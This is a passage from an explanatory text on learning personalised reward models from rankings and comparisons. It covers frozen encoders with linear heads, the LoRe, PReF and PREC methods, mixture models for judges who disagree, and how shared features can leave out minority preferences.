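| Directions that 12 ranked drives leave completely open | 0 | at least 53 |
| Possible places for a thirteenth drive | 1.4 on average | 13 |
| Rankings needed for the same error bound | n | about 11n |

The last row uses the bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for many rankings, with a 5% chance of failure. All these figures assume that the three features cover everything the passenger cares about. Whether they do depends on the data used to train the encoder.

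### Learning from earlier tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied this idea to robots that learn several tasks. They trained preference models on data from earlier tasks, then adapted them to a new task with a handful of comparisons. They reduced the number of answers needed from people by using more data, whereas most researchers had tried to do so by choosing each question carefully. They needed few enough answers to train robot policies with real users.

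The approach was inspired by meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. Meta-learning often updates the whole network for each task, whereas using a frozen encoder with a linear head means updating only the head's few weights. The head needs less data, but it can't correct the features if the new task depends on something the earlier ones didn't.

Earlier training can also mislead, as it often did in the SIRL experiments on reusing preference-trained networks.

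### Reward models for language models

The reward models used to train language models have the same structure. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers before it predicts the next word. To build a reward model, a designer keeps this network and replaces the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score. If e(x, y) is the list of numbers for prompt x and response y, the reward is

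r(x, y) = w·e(x, y).

The list replaces a trajectory's feature total. It can be very long. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a model that produces 4,096 numbers for each response, and one person could not supply enough comparisons to set that many weights separately.

LoRe therefore adds a layer, shared by everyone, that turns the 4,096 numbers into a few base rewards, each of which can score any response by itself. A person's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. With six base rewards, the shared layer has 24,576 weights, which the program learns from everybody's answers. Each new person then needs only six more weights.

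In this setting, people compare responses to the same prompt. Comparing twelve responses to a request for a poem may show whether someone likes rhyme, but not how cautious they want medical advice to be. A new person's comparisons therefore need to cover several prompts, even if there are few weights to learn.

### A set of weights for each person

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for personal weights with a question that divides people 51% to 49%. A shared reward model that chooses the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. Choosing each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everybody about half the time.

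Researchers replaced the last layer of a small language model with up to 128 reward features and trained the features together with a separate list of weights for each person. For a new person, they froze the features and fitted only that person's weights.

The main tests used simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The network had to learn useful features from 60,829 comparisons without being given these properties. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, it predicted about 70% of their other preferences correctly. Ten answers, even perfect ones, could not identify a person exactly, because there were 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. About 30 comparisons were enough for good predictions, and more helped only slightly.

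Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers. More complicated reward heads also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters to fit to ten answers.

Barreto and colleagues also studied whom to ask when training the features. Suppose m people each give n answers. Let V₁ be the average variance of the model's error from one answer to another by the same person, and V₂ the variance of the average error from one person to another. For large m, their bound on the gap between the error in training and the error on new people is roughly proportional to

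√((V₁/n + V₂) / m).

More answers from the same people reduce only the first term. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, 1,000 people who give one answer each give a bound about seven times smaller than ten people who give 100 each. But the bound limits only the gap between the two errors, and both could be large. With one answer per person, almost any feature could explain the data, because the program can give each person whatever weight fits their answer, so some people need to answer several questions to show which preferences go together.

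LoRe's tests include both real and simulated people. The common model in the table below also fits a linear reward to the 4,096 numbers, but gives everyone the same weights. The percentages are for unseen preferences from people whose answers were not used to train the base rewards.

| New people | Comparisons from each | Common model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
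| 1,000 simulated users with similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 people judging summaries, after training on 2,000 answers | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| The same 20 people, after training on 3,000 answers | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 participants in PRISM, an international study | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users compared only their highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, so those tests were fairly easy. On the summaries, LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 as the training data increased, mainly because the common model improved.

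The ten-point gain on PRISM is remarkable for about four comparisons per person. Two other personalisation methods that Bose and colleagues tested on the same people did slightly worse than the common model. But some of LoRe's gain may come from a better reward for everyone rather than from the personal weights. The main comparisons between methods don't include LoRe's base rewards with the same weights for everyone, which would separate the two effects.

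*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, PReF, which actively chooses the questions it asks each new person. With 15 chosen questions, PReF predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones. It needed only five answers from a new user to beat a single model shared by all users, although language models simulated most of the users in these tests.

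PReF also learned weights for 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons from each, and used them to revise responses written by GPT-4o. In 15 further comparisons, volunteers preferred the revised responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base rewards came entirely from simulated users, so it's encouraging that they were useful for real people. But volunteers could also have preferred a revision because it improved the response for almost everyone. Showing them responses revised for somebody else would have tested this.

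Base rewards are not unique. A program can double one of them and halve everyone's weight on it, or mix several together and adjust the weights, without changing any prediction. A person's weights make sense only with the encoder used to fit them. If the designer retrains the encoder, the program has to refit the weights to the original answers, so those answers are worth keeping.

Once the weights are known, the program still has to turn them into behaviour. For robots, it can use successor features or a forward–backward representation. For language models, Bose and colleagues point to methods that train one model for each base reward and combine the models when answering, so new weights don't require training another one.

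### When the judges disagree

Rankings often come from many people, with no record of who wants what. Suppose 60 passengers rank three drives from fastest to slowest, and 40 rank them from slowest to fastest. The only feature is speed, with totals of 2, 1 and 0. If a program combines all the rankings, the faster drive in every pair wins 60% of the comparisons.

The best-fitting weight on speed under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.27. With this weight, the model predicts a 57% chance that a passenger prefers the fastest drive to the middle one, and a 63% chance that they prefer it to the slowest. These probabilities would fit somebody who hardly cares about speed, yet all 100 passengers care a great deal. A small positive weight favours the same behaviour as a large one, so the policy trained on this reward will still drive as fast as possible, and the 40 passengers who prefer slow drives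 will get the opposite of what they want.

A mixture model assumes several groups, each with its own reward. Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, combined this idea with linear rewards on fixed features. If group g makes up a share α_g of the judges, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = Σ α_g P_g(ranking),

where the sum runs over the groups and P_g is the Plackett–Luce probability under group g's weights. Earlier theory covered mixtures over a fixed list of items. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the approach to rewards that can also score new items.

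Programs often fit such a model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps.

1. Using the current weights, calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group.
2. Refit each group's weights, counting each ranking in proportion to that probability, and update the group's share.

For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and a ranking has probability 0.4 under the first group's reward and 0.01 under the second's. The first step assigns the ranking to the first group with probability 0.4/0.41, or about 98%.

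Longer rankings make the groups easier to separate. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that rank responses A, B, C and D. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three responses have the same distribution in both populations, so only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer C to D.

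Rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items cannot guarantee that k groups can be told apart. Separate pairs are therefore too short even for two groups, while rankings of 12 items avoid this particular problem for up to six groups. A program can also avoid it by recording who gave each answer, because several comparisons from one person can then show which preferences go together, much as a longer ranking does.

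MoPLEx fits a Plackett–Luce mixture to language-model responses. The first dataset in the table contains rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and each criterion counts as a group. The second contains pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles.

| Result | Four criteria | Twelve profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right group, best Bradley–Terry mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
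| Rankings assigned to the right group, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Guessing would assign 25% of the rankings correctly in the first dataset and about 8% in the second. The Bradley–Terry mixtures barely beat guessing on the first, as the theory predicts for separate pairs. But a mixture doesn't help every group. For rankings by truthfulness, MoPLEx ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% for the best single model.

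MoPLEx also lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses and placing them all at the bottom. This raised accuracy on the four criteria from 70.7% to 75.0%. But nobody judged the extra responses, so they add no information about who agrees with whom. Any benefit must come from the assumption that every group would rank them last, which was often but not always true.

### A few rewards for many users

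Giving every user a separate policy is impractical for some machines. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, so each extra policy adds work. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method designed for such cases that gives each group of similar users one reward and one policy.

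PREC first trains an encoder on everyone's recorded behaviour, without preference labels, to predict how each action will change the state. It then freezes the encoder and alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting a small reward network for each group. Each user also slightly influences the rewards of the other groups, which prevents the reward networks of groups with few members from overfitting. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group from the recorded behaviour.

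Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four simulated robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short segments as good or bad instead of ranking them. Users' scores for a segment were weighted averages of three hidden qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. The table shows users' scores for the resulting behaviour, from 0 to 1, averaged over the four robots and over versions with two, three and five groups.

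| Version | All users | Least satisfied 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Without the shared predictive encoder | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Without influence across groups | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Without either | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The shared encoder helped users overall and also helped the least satisfied users. PREC also did better than either a common policy or a separate reward for each user when there were three or five groups and the labels had no errors. These results come from simulated users labelling single segments, so they don't show how well PREC would work with rankings from people.

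Even with five groups, 30 users average six per group. A user whose preferences differ from everyone else's still has to share a reward with people who want something else, and the average for the least satisfied 30% (nine users) could hide this mismatch.

### Features that leave out a minority

Sharing helps a small group only if the shared features include what its members care about. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) studied small groups whose members are already known. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to benefit whichever group is worst off. In a test with film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before it did nearly as well as the majority.

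Much of this is due to having too little data. When a reward is learned separately for one group, the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers from that group. If a minority supplies 500 of 10,000 answers, its bound is about 4.5 times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

SharedRep-RLHF learns a layer of shared traits from everyone and gives each group its own weights on them, so a minority group's answers need to determine only a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it consistently served minorities better than MaxMin-RLHF in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, with gains of up to 20% in win rate.

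This helps a minority that values the same traits as everyone else, but to a different degree. It can't help with a trait the shared layer doesn't represent. In SharedRep-RLHF and LoRe, the weights also can't be negative and must add up to 1, so if every base reward scores one response above another, the model can't represent anyone who prefers the second. Barreto's and Shenfeld's methods allow negative weights, so they can represent a person who dislikes what others like, but an omitted trait still has no effect.

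A test by Barreto's group suggests that this problem is real. They took features from a common model, trained without distinguishing between people, and fitted new weights on them for each person. This did no better than giving everyone the same reward, apparently because features learned from average preferences lacked the information needed to predict individual ones. Predictions improved substantially when the group instead learned the features with separate weights for each person.

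That solution works only if people who share the minority's concern took part in the training. Suppose 1% of people care about something that nobody else notices. If 20 people train the features, as in LoRe's test on summaries, there is an 82% chance that none of them has this concern. Among 643 people, as in LoRe's PRISM test, about six would have it, but they would supply only about 25 of the 2,500 comparisons. A program that can keep only a few base rewards would probably not use one of them for this concern.

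Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six base rewards brought little improvement in one test. They suggest choosing the number by checking how much of the variation in people's answers each additional base reward explains. This works well on average, but it can miss a concern that affects only 1% of people, because that concern explains very little of the variation. A designer who wants to protect small groups should also check the model's accuracy for each person, especially those it predicts worst.

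Designers can include what the preference data leave out in several ways. An encoder trained without labels, as in PREC, doesn't directly favour the majority's preferences, but it may still lose details that have little effect on what happens next, such as an object's colour. Designers can also add hand-written features to the learned ones, as Barreto and colleagues suggest for qualities such as safety. People can also supply their own features. Katz and colleagues had some success learning one extra feature per driver, but they needed 70 training answers from each, many more than a short ranking provides.

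A small set of shared features at least makes an omission easier to notice, because a ranking that depends on a missing feature will probably fit badly. If the passenger gives the same answers when asked again, the designer can ask the passenger about the drives that fit worst and add a feature based on the response.
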